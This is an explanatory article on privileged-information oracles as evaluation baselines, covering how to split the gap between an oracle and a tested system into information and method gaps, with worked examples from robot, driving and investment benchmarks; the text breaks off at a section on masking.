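# Privileged-information oracles as baselines in AI safety evaluation

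## What a privileged-information oracle is

A privileged-information oracle is a baseline for tests of AI systems. It is a version of the system under test, or a separate solver, that receives facts no deployed system would have, such as the exact position of every object in a room or the correct label for every case. An evaluator runs the oracle and the tested system on the same tasks and compares their scores. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) made this comparison using coding agents (language models that write and run programs) that controlled simulated robots. On the same 391 tasks, the strongest agent solved 77% with full access to the simulator and 30% when it relied on the robot's sensors.

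Safety researchers make such comparisons for household robots, for modules that block dangerous actions, and for monitors that watch a robot or a language model for signs of failure. The comparison is easy to run in simulation, because the simulator already holds the answers, but the result is harder to interpret. A difference of 47 points could come from poor perception, poor planning, or a task that is impossible with those sensors, and researchers can't tell which from the two scores alone.

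The word "oracle" has two other related meanings. In software engineering, a test oracle decides whether a program's output is correct, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys ways to automate that decision. Robot benchmarks also contain such a checker. The one in *Embodied First Exam* applies the same success rule to privileged and ordinary attempts, and is not itself being compared. "Oracle AI" is a proposed design for a powerful AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and *Thinking inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses methods for controlling it. Researchers use a privileged-information oracle for measurement and do not intend to deploy it.

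### State, observation and policy

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 870 simulated household tasks, opens with the example of a robot instructed to make a kitchen safe. A faucet is running, and the robot has to find it, turn it off and confirm that the water has stopped.

The simulator state is the complete record of this kitchen at one moment. It stores, as numbers, where every object is, how fast it is moving, and whether the faucet is on. *Simulation*, a chapter in the manual of the physics simulator MuJoCo, lists the components of that simulator's state, including positions, velocities, the activation of motors or artificial muscles, the time, and the current control signals. If a user copies the full state into a second instance of the simulation, the next step is identical in both.

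An evaluator can therefore return a simulation to an earlier state, which is impossible with a real kitchen. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the state of simulated robot runs at regular points, restored it, and ran 128,340 alternative continuations. They first checked that, with random disturbances switched off, a restored run reproduced the original.

An observation is what the robot receives. In *SCOPER*, it receives images from along its route when it moves, up to eight images when it scans a room, and one image before and one after it handles something. It isn't told whether an action worked. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. At time *t*, the robot chooses its action from the observations *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ and its own past actions, whereas an oracle with the true state *s*ₜ can choose from that state directly.

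Partial observability means that the observations leave out some of the state that matters. The robot may be facing the wrong way, or the faucet may be in the next room. A good policy then uses some of its moves to look around, even though looking changes nothing in the kitchen. The oracle already knows where the faucet is and goes straight to the sink, so some of its advantage comes from not having to search.

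Wei and colleagues tested how much models depend on the pictures by replacing them with black images, roughly the reverse of an oracle. The strongest model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 6.1%, although it still carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution. It could infer a procedure from the instruction, but not what the particular kitchen needed.

Some facts leave little or no trace in an image, so better vision would not always reveal them. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety module that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The module lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed 85% of the time with the ordinary camera alone. In a second task, the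 arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether one was coming. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a less than 20% chance of one.

### What different oracles receive

The term "oracle" alone is vague, since papers use it for baselines with quite different privileges. It helps to ask exactly what each oracle received.

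- The true state: in *Embodied First Exam*, the privileged agent reads the position of every object straight from the simulator.
- The safety rules: Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a safety filter (a module that checks each proposed action and replaces it when it would lead to failure) that must work out from camera images that a wet-floor sign means "keep away", and compared it with an oracle that has the correct rules from the start.
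- The output of one component: in *SCOPER*, "oracle perception" supplies the true condition of every visible object, and the model still does its own planning.
- The outcome label: Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues consider an idealised failure detector that flags every doomed run at once.
- The future: Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tests an investment agent in a synthetic market, and his strongest oracle follows the sequence of holdings that turned out best in hindsight.

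Some of these privileges are easier to give a real system than others. A designer could add a thermal camera or write down the rule about wet-floor signs, but no sensor can provide next month's returns. If a system does worse than an oracle that knows the true state, the gap may be a reason to improve its sensors. Some of the gap between a system and an oracle that knows the future is due to luck, which no design could capture.

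Privilege also comes in degrees. *USB Gym* (2026), a simulated task in which a controller steers an ultrasound probe towards a target view, compares baselines with different amounts of information. The most privileged is an oracle that gets the exact motion that leads to the target. The next is a controller that works from organ outlines taken from CT data. The same controller is also tested with outlines drawn by a trained model, so the difference in performance between the two measures the benefit of correct outlines. Two of the least privileged baselines are a probe that never moves and one that performs a fixed sweep without reading any image. All the baselines face the same targets from the same starting positions, so that differences in performance don't just reflect easier episodes.

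Some oracles get extra abilities as well as extra information. The privileged agent in *Embodied First Exam* can also reset the simulation any number of times, so it can retry a grasp until it works, and the 77% includes the benefit of those resets. Alzahrani's stricter definition requires an oracle to have perfect knowledge of the hidden state, operate under the same constraints and costs as the system, and differ from it only in its information and in an explicitly stated set of permitted actions. This definition is better for measuring the value of information, though many published oracles don't meet it.

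### Teachers and baselines

The phrase "privileged information" comes from learning using privileged information, an approach to training that Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced in 2009. As Lopez-Paz, Vapnik and colleagues (2015) explain in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, an ordinary learner trains on pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* describes an example and *y* is its correct label. A teacher adds *x*\*, further information about the example. The learner can use *x*\* during training but has only *x* at test time. The hope is that it will perform better than a learner trained without *x*\*.

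Robotics researchers adopted the same arrangement. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), a driving agent first learned with access to the true layout of its surroundings and the positions of all traffic participants. It then taught a second agent that drives from camera images alone, and only this second agent was meant for the road. Kim and colleagues similarly use infrared images of the pan of wax to help train a model that later runs on the ordinary camera, and they report safer but more cautious behaviour.

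In evaluation, the evaluator compares the tested system's score with the oracle's, rather than using the oracle to train a student. The same solver can serve both purposes, and Wang and colleagues suggest using their privileged setting to generate training data too. But a good baseline isn't necessarily a good teacher. A solver that goes straight to the running faucet shows that the robot's skills are sufficient to turn it off, but doesn't show a student how to search for it.

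### Three jobs for a privileged baseline

Evaluators use a privileged baseline to show that a task can be solved, to establish an upper bound on performance, or to find which part of a system fails. Each use requires different conditions, so an oracle suited to one can be useless for another.

The least demanding use of an oracle is to show that a task can be solved. If a benchmark contains impossible tasks, every system fails them and the failures look like incompetence. Wei and colleagues guarded against this with a privileged "teacher" that reads the task specification and the simulator state, then attempts each task with the skills available to the tested models. They kept only the tasks it completed. The teacher can be slow or clumsy, since one success is enough to show that a task is solvable. But it must use the same actions and meet the same success rule as the tested models, or its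 success wouldn't show that the task is possible for them.

Even a fair success by an oracle shows that the skills are sufficient for a solver that knows where everything is, but is little evidence that the pictures contain enough information to solve the task. Wei and colleagues tested that with ten people, who had the same interface and action budget as the models and solved 95.4% of the tasks in the version where a player can pick out objects by name. An oracle's failure is even weaker evidence, because the solver may have acted poorly. In *Embodied First Exam*, agents sometimes fail a task with full access but solve it through the sensors.

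A ceiling asks for much more, since the oracle now has to be about as good as its information allows. Alzahrani writes the quantity as

*J*\*(*I*, *A*) = sup { *J*(π) : π uses only the information *I* and the actions *A* },

which is the best score *J* that any policy π could reach with that information and those actions. More information or more actions can only raise it or leave it where it was. An actual oracle is a single policy, so its score can fall anywhere below *J*\*. Wang and colleagues call their privileged success rate an "approximate upper bound" and say that it holds over a set of tasks, not for each one. The approximation can be loose. On the same 391 privileged tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 77%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59% and Gemini 4 Argon 43%. All three had the same facts and the same resets. A benchmark that had run only the last of them would have reported a much lower ceiling,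 and it would have been measuring the limits of the agent more than the limits of the tasks.

An oracle's score depends as much on the actions it is permitted as on its solver. The market in Alzahrani's study switches between hidden regimes (boom, stagnation and crisis), and the score is the Sharpe ratio, average return divided by volatility. An oracle given the current regime but allowed only to switch between two fixed portfolios gained 0.07 ± 0.08 over the best fixed mix, which is indistinguishable from zero. An oracle with the same information and a separate portfolio for each regime gained 0.28 ± 0.08. Someone who had run only the restricted version might have concluded that knowing the regime doesn't help.

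Even when the oracle's score is a valid upper bound, the gap between it and the system's score combines the effect of information the system had no way to know with the effect of the system's own mistakes.

An evaluator uses a component oracle to find which part of a system fails, replacing one part with ground truth, leaving the rest unchanged, and running the system again. Wei and colleagues tested two such oracles on ten models. Giving the models the true condition of every visible object raised success rates by 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points. Telling them whether their last action had worked raised success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 points, at least three times as much for every model. This result is useful to developers of later systems, but it doesn't show that the models judge outcomes worse than they perceive objects. Wei and colleagues decline to rank the two abilities because the two kinds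 of feedback differ in how much information they contain and how directly they bear on the task.

If replacing a component with an oracle improves the score, that component was a bottleneck, but the lack of a gain may only mean that there is another bottleneck further down. Alzahrani gave his agent the true regime in place of its own poor estimate, and the score barely changed (+0.041 ± 0.153). Regime detection may still matter, because the next component, which generates scenarios of future returns, preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between boom and crisis, so most of any improvement upstream would have been lost. He records such results as "unresolved", which seems right.

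The gain from replacing part of a system with an oracle also depends on the rest of the system. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) examines a system that answers spatial questions about images and decides, for each question, whether to use a model that generates imagined views. The system scored 77.3%. When ground truth was used to make that decision, the score rose to 88.0%, and when ground truth was also used to pick the best of the sampled camera paths, it reached 95.3%. The paper calls these gains "conditional headroom" and says they are neither a unique causal breakdown nor a bound that would hold for other models. The second gain was measured with the first correction already in place and only on the paths this system sampled.

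A component oracle gives a poor estimate of the highest achievable score, because the system keeps every fault in the parts that the evaluator didn't change. In *SCOPER*, reliably telling GPT-6 Astra whether each action had worked raised its score from 42.1% to about 49%, on tasks that people solved 95% of the time without that information.

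## Separating what the system could not know from what it did badly

To separate these two effects, an evaluator needs a third score, the observation-limited optimum, which is the best score any system could reach with the observations and actions the test permits. The gap between the oracle's score and this optimum is due to missing information, and the gap between this optimum and the system's score is due to the system's own mistakes.

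### Why more information cannot lower the best score

The observation-limited optimum is one case of *J*\*(*I*, *A*), the best score attainable with information *I* and actions *A*. Strictly, *J*\* is a supremum, because policies may get arbitrarily close to this score without any of them reaching it.

Alzahrani proves that *J*\* can't fall when *I* or *A* grows. Suppose that *I*₁ is part of *I*₂ and *A*₁ is part of *A*₂. A policy that needs only *I*₁ still works when *I*₂ is available, since it can ignore the extra facts, and all its actions are still allowed. So every policy that was available before is still available, perhaps along with some new ones. The best of a larger set is at least as good as the best of a smaller one, which gives

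*J*\*(*I*₁, *A*₁) ≤ *J*\*(*I*₂, *A*₂).

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018), a paper on robots that gather information, uses the same argument to prove that the expected value of an observation is never negative.

The result applies only when getting the information uses no time or other resources. If a thermal camera takes time to use or drains a robot's battery, the best policy may leave it off. The result also applies only to the best policy. A trained system can perform worse when it receives another input, because training may not teach it to ignore irrelevant information.

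### Splitting the gap

Let *S* be the simulator state, *O* the permitted observations and π the tested system. An optimal oracle scores *J*\*(*S*, *A*). Adding and subtracting the observation-limited optimum, *J*\*(*O*, *A*), gives

*J*\*(*S*, *A*) − *J*(π) = [*J*\*(*S*, *A*) − *J*\*(*O*, *A*)] + [*J*\*(*O*, *A*) − *J*(π)]

or, in words, gap to the oracle = information gap + method gap.

Neither gap can be negative. The oracle has at least as much information as the system, so its best score is at least *J*\*(*O*, *A*). The system's score cannot exceed *J*\*(*O*, *A*), which is the maximum over a set of policies that includes the system.

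The equation holds only if the oracle and the system have the same actions, the same scoring rule and the same mix of tasks. If the oracle has a larger set of actions *A*⁺, the total includes another term, *J*\*(*S*, *A*⁺) − *J*\*(*S*, *A*), which is the value of the extra actions to a solver that already knows the state. The 47-point difference in *Embodied First Exam* includes such a term, because the privileged agent could reset the simulation. If the oracle falls short of its own optimum, the measured gap is smaller than the true total.

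### The wet corridor

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two corridors. The short one gives a reward of 10 if the floor is dry and −20 if it is wet, because the robot slips. The long one always gives a reward of 4. The short corridor is wet with probability 0.3, and the robot can't see the floor before it chooses.

The oracle observes whether the floor is wet. It takes the short corridor when the floor is dry and the long one otherwise, and averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A blind policy can't adapt its choice to the floor. Always taking the short corridor averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, always taking the long one averages 4, and any mixture falls in between. The observation-limited optimum is therefore 4.

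Suppose the tested method scores 3.5, as it would if it took the short corridor one time in six. It is then 4.7 points behind the oracle, with 4.2 from the information gap and 0.5 from the method gap. A developer who saw only the total might spend months improving the robot's planner, even though a perfect planner would raise the score by only 0.5.

Suppose the robot can inspect the corridor first, which lowers its score by 1. The best policy is then to inspect and choose as the oracle would, which averages 8.2 − 1 = 7.2. The oracle doesn't need to inspect, so it still averages 8.2. The robot behaves as before and still scores 3.5, but the information gap is now 1.0 and the method gap is 3.7, mostly because the robot doesn't inspect the corridor.

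Real sensors make mistakes. If the inspection gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the floor is wet or dry, the robot takes the short corridor correctly in 63% of runs and wrongly in 3%, and takes the long one in the remaining 34%. It averages 6.3 − 0.6 + 1.36 = 7.06, or 6.06 after subtracting 1 for the inspection.

| Before choosing, the robot may | Observation-limited optimum | Information gap | Method gap |
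|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0.50 |
| inspect, always correctly | 7.20 | 1.00 | 3.70 |
| inspect, correctly 90% of the time | 6.06 | 2.14 | 2.56 |

The split also depends on how often the evaluator makes the floor wet. Call that probability *p* and rule out inspection again. The oracle averages 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 10 − 6*p*. The blind robot gets 10 − 30*p* from the short corridor and 4 from the long one, so the short corridor is the better choice up to *p* = 0.2. Subtracting the better of the two from the oracle's average gives

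information gap = min(24*p*, 6 − 6*p*).

When wet floors are rare, the blind robot takes the short corridor and loses 24 relative to the long one each time it slips. When they are common, it takes the long corridor and misses a gain of 6 each time the short one was dry. The information gap peaks at 4.8 when *p* = 0.2, where the two options are equally good for the blind robot. It is only 0.24 at *p* = 0.01 and 0.6 at *p* = 0.9. An evaluator can therefore make the same sensors look adequate or badly lacking by changing the share of wet floors. If the robot can make a perfect inspection that subtracts 1 from its score, the information gap never exceeds 1, and inspecting is worthwhile only when *p* is between 1/24 and 5/6.

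The example also tacitly assumes that the best blind policy is chosen with knowledge that *p* is 0.3. *J*\* is a maximum over all policies, including one written by somebody who knows the test's statistics exactly. A robot that has never been in the building has to learn those statistics, and the decomposition counts what it loses while learning as part of the method gap.

The information gap also depends on the scoring rule. If the evaluator counts only the share of runs without a slip, a robot that always takes the long corridor gets a perfect score, so the gap is zero.

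### Bounding the middle score

For most realistic tasks, nobody can calculate the observation-limited optimum. The standard model of such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts on a hidden state and receives an incomplete observation after each action. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) explains that the optimal action depends on the whole history of actions and observations. The agent can summarise that history as a belief, a probability for each possible state, but the number of beliefs it might reach grows very quickly.

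*Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) gives an example from stock control. A shop orders goods each period without ever observing which of three demand distributions currently applies. Earlier researchers had found the optimal policy for five periods by solving about 138,000 small optimisation problems. With ten periods and three possible ordering costs, the same approach would require solving about a trillion.

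An evaluator can still find limits on either side. Any policy that respects the permitted observations gives a lower limit *L*, because the optimum is at least as good. Any calculation that gives the solver extra information and then finds the best policy gives an upper limit *U*. It follows that

- the method gap lies between *L* − *J*(π) and *U* − *J*(π);
- the information gap lies between *J*\*(*S*, *A*) − *U* and *J*\*(*S*, *A*) − *L*.

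Testing people is often an easy way to get a lower limit on the best score possible without privileged information. In *SCOPER*, the privileged teacher completes every task by construction and people scored 95.4%, so the information gap is at most 4.6 points if the tasks those people played are representative. Most of the strongest model's distance from the teacher is then a method gap. *Embodied First Exam* has no comparable score between its 77% and 30%. A system that reached 50% through the same sensors would show that at least 20 points of the difference were a method gap.

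Useful upper limits are harder to find. Setting *U* to the obvious limit, the oracle's own score *J*\*(*S*, *A*), shows only that the information gap is at least zero. To show that a task requires more information than the sensors provide, an evaluator needs a tighter limit.

#### The value of perfect information

Decision analysts call the information gap the value of information. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before a decision, and asked what the offer is worth. An article on cur.at works through his example of a company bidding for a contract. If the company doesn't know the lowest rival bid, its best bid is 966.2, which gives an expected profit of 421.8. The clairvoyant's offer is worth the expected profit if the company learns the lowest rival bid before bidding, minus 421.8.

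In the corridor without inspection, the expected value of perfect information is 8.2 − 4 = 4.2. If the robot's owner is indifferent to risk, this is also the most they should pay per run for a perfect moisture sensor. For other attitudes to risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility from the highest price worth paying for the information.

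Howard's calculation defines the quantity, but to compute it the analyst still has to find the best decision that could be made without the clairvoyant. That is easy for a single bid but very hard when a robot makes hundreds of decisions.

#### QMDP

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced an approximation, now known as QMDP, that gives a tighter upper limit. The solver first works out *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting with full knowledge of the state from then on. Let *b*(*s*) be the agent's current probability for state *s*. The ordinary state-reading oracle is worth

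Σₛ *b*(*s*) maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*),

because it picks the best action separately in each state. QMDP reverses the order:

maxₐ Σₛ *b*(*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The agent now has to choose one action for all the states it considers possible, and learns the true state only afterwards. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes this as partial observability that disappears after a single step, and notes that the resulting bound is at least as tight as the oracle's.

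In the corridor without inspection there is only one decision, so QMDP gives exactly 4. With the inspection that is right 90% of the time, QMDP overestimates the optimum, giving 7.2 instead of 6.06, because it assumes that any first step reveals the truth.

The error can be much larger. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) uses a small guessing game in which an agent is in one of two states with equal probability. The agent can guess the state, earning a reward of 1 if it is right, or wait, in which case the state switches with probability 0.2. If the agent sees nothing while it waits, its expected reward can't exceed 0.5. QMDP gives almost 1 when future rewards are discounted only slightly, because it assumes that waiting reveals the state and the next guess is always right. A refinement called the fast informed bound assumes that the agent learns only the state it has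 just left. After one wait, that state is still the right answer 80% of the time, so the limit falls to about 0.8, still well above 0.5.

The same flaw makes QMDP a poor way to control a robot that needs to look around. Suppose the corridor robot could also wait without penalty. QMDP would value waiting at 8.2 and inspecting at 7.2, so the robot would wait, learn nothing, and make the same calculation again. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* proves that solvers of this family lose value whenever the benefit of an informative action exceeds its penalty. The limits they give tend to be loosest on tasks that require searching or checking, which are the tasks where an evaluator most wants to know the information gap.

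#### Charging for foresight

Brown and colleagues tighten the upper limit by letting the solver use extra information and charging it for doing so. They subtract a penalty *z* from the reward *r*. The penalty can depend on the actions and on the hidden facts, but its average must not be positive for any policy that uses only the permitted information. If π is such a policy, then

E[*r*(π)] ≤ E[*r*(π) − *z*(π)] ≤ sup { E[*r*(π′) − *z*(π′)] : π′ may use the extra information }.

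The left-hand inequality holds because subtracting a term that averages zero or less can't lower the average total. The right-hand one holds because the informed solver could always act like π. So the penalised oracle's score is an upper limit for every permitted policy, including the best one.

With a penalty of zero, the limit is the oracle's score, which is 8.2 in the corridor example. Suppose instead that the penalty for taking the short corridor is the amount by which knowing the floor's condition changes the robot's expected score. Without that knowledge the expected score is 1, so the penalty is 10 − 1 = 9 when the floor is dry and −20 − 1 = −21 when it is wet, which adds 21 to the score. For a blind robot that takes the short corridor, the penalty averages 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 21 = 0, so it is allowed. The oracle now scores 1 in the short corridor whether the floor is wet or dry, so it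 always takes the long one and scores 4. The limit is therefore exactly the best average score a blind robot can achieve.

A rougher penalty is still useful. Halving both charges makes the short corridor worth 5.5 when dry and −9.5 when wet, so the oracle averages 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.05. This shows that at least 3.15 of the oracle's advantage comes from information the robot doesn't have.

Brown and colleagues prove that some penalty always gives the exact optimum. Building it requires the value of every future situation under the best permitted policy, which is what the analyst is trying to find, so in practice they use an approximation. In one version of the stock problem, where the aim is to minimise costs, their simplest ordering rule cost $111 on average and the penalised lower limit was $92. The approximation had ignored the cost of holding unsold stock after demand collapsed. Once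 they included it, the improved rule cost $107.5 and the limit rose to $107.0. The optimum is between those two figures, up to simulation error, so the original rule had a method gap of about $3.50 to $4, far less than the $19 that the first two figures allowed.

They also calculated the limit for a shop that can see the current demand distribution and pays no penalty, which is close to what a state-reading oracle does in a robot benchmark. This limit was well below the others across the 84 versions of the problem, which made it much less useful. Balseiro and Brown (2019) describe the same weakness in many problems, where perfect information is so valuable that the limit it gives is not very informative.

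This approach would be hard to use for a robot that works from camera images. The penalty compares expectations with and without the extra information, so the evaluator needs an estimate of what a viewer of those images should believe. Somebody must also be able to solve the penalised problem optimally, which is realistic for stock orders but not yet for most household tasks.

### Restricting the expert in a driving simulator

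An evaluator can also take away some of the oracle's information and measure how much its score falls. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, although the aim was to build a better teacher. The teacher was a privileged expert, as in *Learning by Cheating*.

The study started with an existing rule-based expert called PDM-Lite. It reads the exact position, velocity and acceleration of every vehicle and pedestrian from the simulator, including those hidden behind other objects, and follows a detailed route along the lanes. The student, TransFuser v5, has cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and navigates by a single target point ahead. When the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the student's sensors, the student gets an example of braking for no visible reason.

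To match what the student can see, Nguyen and colleagues made the expert ignore traffic lights that the camera doesn't show and road users outside the camera's view, with allowance for weather and darkness. They also capped the expert's speed at the typical speed of nearby traffic when that was below the posted limit. To match what the student can estimate, they made the expert brake near visible hazards even without a predicted collision, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic.

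The restricted expert drove about as well as the original. Both had a driving score of 73 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 much shorter routes, the scores were 96.8 and 97.0. So knowing about hidden pedestrians and unseen traffic lights helped this kind of driver very little, at least by this measure. The restricted expert still knew the exact positions of everything in view, so its scores don't show the limit of what a camera-based driver could do.

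The student's results did change. Nguyen and colleagues made the following changes one after another, keeping the amount of training data the same and averaging each result over three training runs.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the original expert | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Copies the restricted expert | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Also uses the target point earlier in its network | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
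| Also receives three target points | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

The new teacher raised the student's Longest6 score by about 11.5 points, although the student drove with the same sensors as before. The student's observation-limited optimum therefore hadn't changed, so at least 11.5 of the original 50.5 points between student and expert were a method gap. Changing the network added another 6.7 points without any new information, so about 18 points in total were part of the method gap.

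The last row is harder to classify. The additional target points are new information for the student, but the benchmark had always supplied the full sequence of points, and the earlier model used only one. The extra 1.4 points were part of the method gap if *O* means everything the benchmark permits, but some or all of them may have been part of the information gap if *O* means what the earlier model received. An evaluator has to define *O* before calculating either gap.

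With more data, a larger network, lidar and radar, the student reached 62 on Longest6, 11 points short of the expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to imitation, because small errors build up and the student never learns to recover from them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their sensor comparisons also show why trained systems' scores are a poor substitute for *J*\*. Adding lidar to a camera-only student raised its score from 43 ± 1 to 52 ± 7, but this is the gain under one training method, and the best driver's gain may differ. With lidar and radar fitted, cameras covering 140° did no worse than cameras covering the full circle (57 ± 3 and 54 ± 5).

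The gap was much wider in Town13, a simulated town that the student hadn't seen in training. On a version of the driving score adjusted for long routes, the student scored 4.0 and PDM-Lite 58.5. Training on data from that town raised the student's score to 14.7. The sensors were the same in both cases, so the decomposition counts the improvement as part of the method gap, though one could reasonably say that the first student lacked information about the town. The known wetness probability raised the same issue.

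### An imitation gap that cannot be removed

A student may be unable to copy its teacher however well it learns. According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), this can happen when two states look identical to the student but different to the teacher, and the teacher acts differently in them. The student has to respond to both in the same way, so it must disagree with the teacher in at least one. If such states occur with any positive probability, the smallest possible imitation error is above zero. *RAIL* calls this the irreducible imitation gap.

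It measures disagreement between actions, not loss of score. The difference is clearest in Corners, one of the four test environments. An agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach one corner, chosen at random. Only the teacher knows which corner. A student trained by plain imitation (behaviour cloning) succeeded in 24% of episodes, against 100% for the teacher. A student would succeed about that often if it saw the teacher head for each corner equally often, copied one of those trips and never learned what to do if the corner was wrong.

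But another agent with the student's observations, trained directly by trial and error, succeeded every time because it could visit the corners one after another. The information gap in success rate is therefore zero, and the whole 76-point difference is a method gap, even though exact imitation was impossible.

The information gap reappears if the score includes time. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus 0.01 for every step. The teacher needs 4 steps and earns 0.96. The best search reaches successive corners after 4, 12, 20 and 28 steps, so it takes 16 steps and earns 0.84 on average. Ignoring discounting, knowing the target adds 0.12 to the average reward.

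Mammadov and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting what the teacher can use. Their method trains two encoders (networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers), one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, so that both give nearly the same numbers for the same moment. Information that only the teacher has tends to drop out, because the student's encoder can't reproduce it. The teacher then learns to act from these numbers alone, and the student uses the same policy. As a check, they tried to predict the target corner from the teacher's encoded observations and were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

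With this method, the student succeeded in every episode of both Corners and TunnelVision. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and the student sees only the three in front of it. Behaviour cloning had a 12% success rate there. When the encoders were also trained on the reward, information about the target leaked back in and the student's success rate in Corners fell to 28%.

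Mammadov and colleagues also gave the students of four existing imitation methods the information they had lacked. All four then matched their teachers in the three navigation tasks and came close in the fourth environment, so the mismatch in information caused the failures. In Corners and TunnelVision, however, the student's own observations were enough to succeed, and the mismatch caused failure by making the teacher a bad example.

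The third navigation task shows how easily an evaluator could overestimate an information gap. In CollectHealth, an agent gathers five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are and collects all of them. An agent that learned by trial and error from camera images scored 0.78, and an evaluator with only that result might have estimated the information gap at 0.22. The RAIL student scored 0.98 from the same images, so the gap is at most 0.02.

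The gap between the teacher's and student's scores can also mislead, because a method may shrink it by changing the teacher. In QuarterCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, the full RAIL method left a gap of 117 points. Removing one of its training terms cut the gap to 9 but also lowered the student's score from 2,510 to 2,343. The student sees only the right half of each image, while a conventional teacher reads the position and velocity of every joint. That teacher scored 2,187, which is less than the student scored with or without that term.

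## Why an oracle is not always an upper bound

Extra information can't lower the best possible score, but a particular oracle may still score less than a system that knows less, as the QuarterCheetah teacher did. An oracle is an upper bound for a tested system π only if every link in this chain holds:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*\*(*O*, *A*) ≤ *J*\*(*I*, *A*′) = *J*(oracle).

Here *I* and *A*′ are the oracle's information and actions, which may differ from the system's *O* and *A*. The first inequality holds by definition. The second holds if the oracle has all the system's information and actions, with constraints no tighter and costs no higher. The equality holds if the oracle uses its information optimally, as measured by the same score *J*.

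An oracle with extra abilities, like the resets in *Embodied First Exam*, still gives an upper bound, but a looser one. An oracle with fewer actions than the agent, a different objective or a mediocre planner may give no upper bound at all, and published oracles often have at least one of these faults.

### Too few actions

In Alzahrani's audit of an investment agent, restricting an oracle's actions hid most of the value of knowing the market regime and lowered the apparent upper bound on performance. His synthetic market has ten assets, three of them defensive, and the agent adjusts its portfolio once a month for 69 months. No asset may exceed a quarter of the portfolio, and a cap limits monthly trading. Crises take up about 5% of days and last about 45 trading days on average, so an agent that recognised one could still react in time.

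He compared four reference policies under the same limits and trading costs. The table includes two standard portfolios, one that holds equal amounts of every asset and one with the lowest variance.

| Reference policy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Best fixed mix of the two standard portfolios, ignoring the regime | 0.78 |
| Switches between the two portfolios, knowing the regime | 0.84 |
| Holds a separate portfolio for each regime, knowing the regime | 1.06 |
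| Follows the best sequence of holdings in hindsight | 1.28 |

The agent scored 0.56. Knowing that a crisis has begun is of little use to an investor with no suitable portfolio to move into. An evaluator who ran only the switching oracle would have set the ceiling at 0.84, even though a score of at least 1.06 was possible in that market with the same information.

The amount of headroom also depends on whether the comparison holds risk constant. The switching oracle had a maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) of 16.0%, against 12.4% for the best fixed mix. Its advantage over a fixed mix with the same drawdown was 0.18. The agent took less risk than any of the oracles, with a drawdown of 10.5%. It trailed the best fixed mix by 0.22 on the plain Sharpe ratio but only by 0.04 at equal drawdown.

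### A different objective

A system can also beat the oracle that has a portfolio for each regime. In a separate experiment on ten simulated markets, that oracle scored 1.02. The agent scored 1.14 when Alzahrani gave it the true regime and replaced its model of future returns with clean historical samples from that regime. The agent thus recovered 121% of the gap to the oracle.

The oracle chose each portfolio by trading off average return against variance, while the agent's optimiser also penalised the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. Neither directly maximised the Sharpe ratio over the whole run, which the audit reports, so the oracle wasn't guaranteed to score higher. The agent could also vary its holdings within a regime, and the oracle couldn't. The standard errors are 0.11 and 0.13, so the order might well reverse in another sample. Even then, the oracle wouldn't be an upper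 bound, and Alzahrani calls it a "reference policy".

Evaluators can easily build an oracle that accidentally optimises a different objective from the one the benchmark measures. For example, a robot planner that minimises travel time gives a poor upper bound for a benchmark that counts collisions, even if it reads the full simulator state.

### When a perfect component changes nothing

Component oracles have their own problem, called masking, in which a fault further down the system hides the benefit of a repair. This happened when Alzahrani gave his agent the true regime and its score barely changed.

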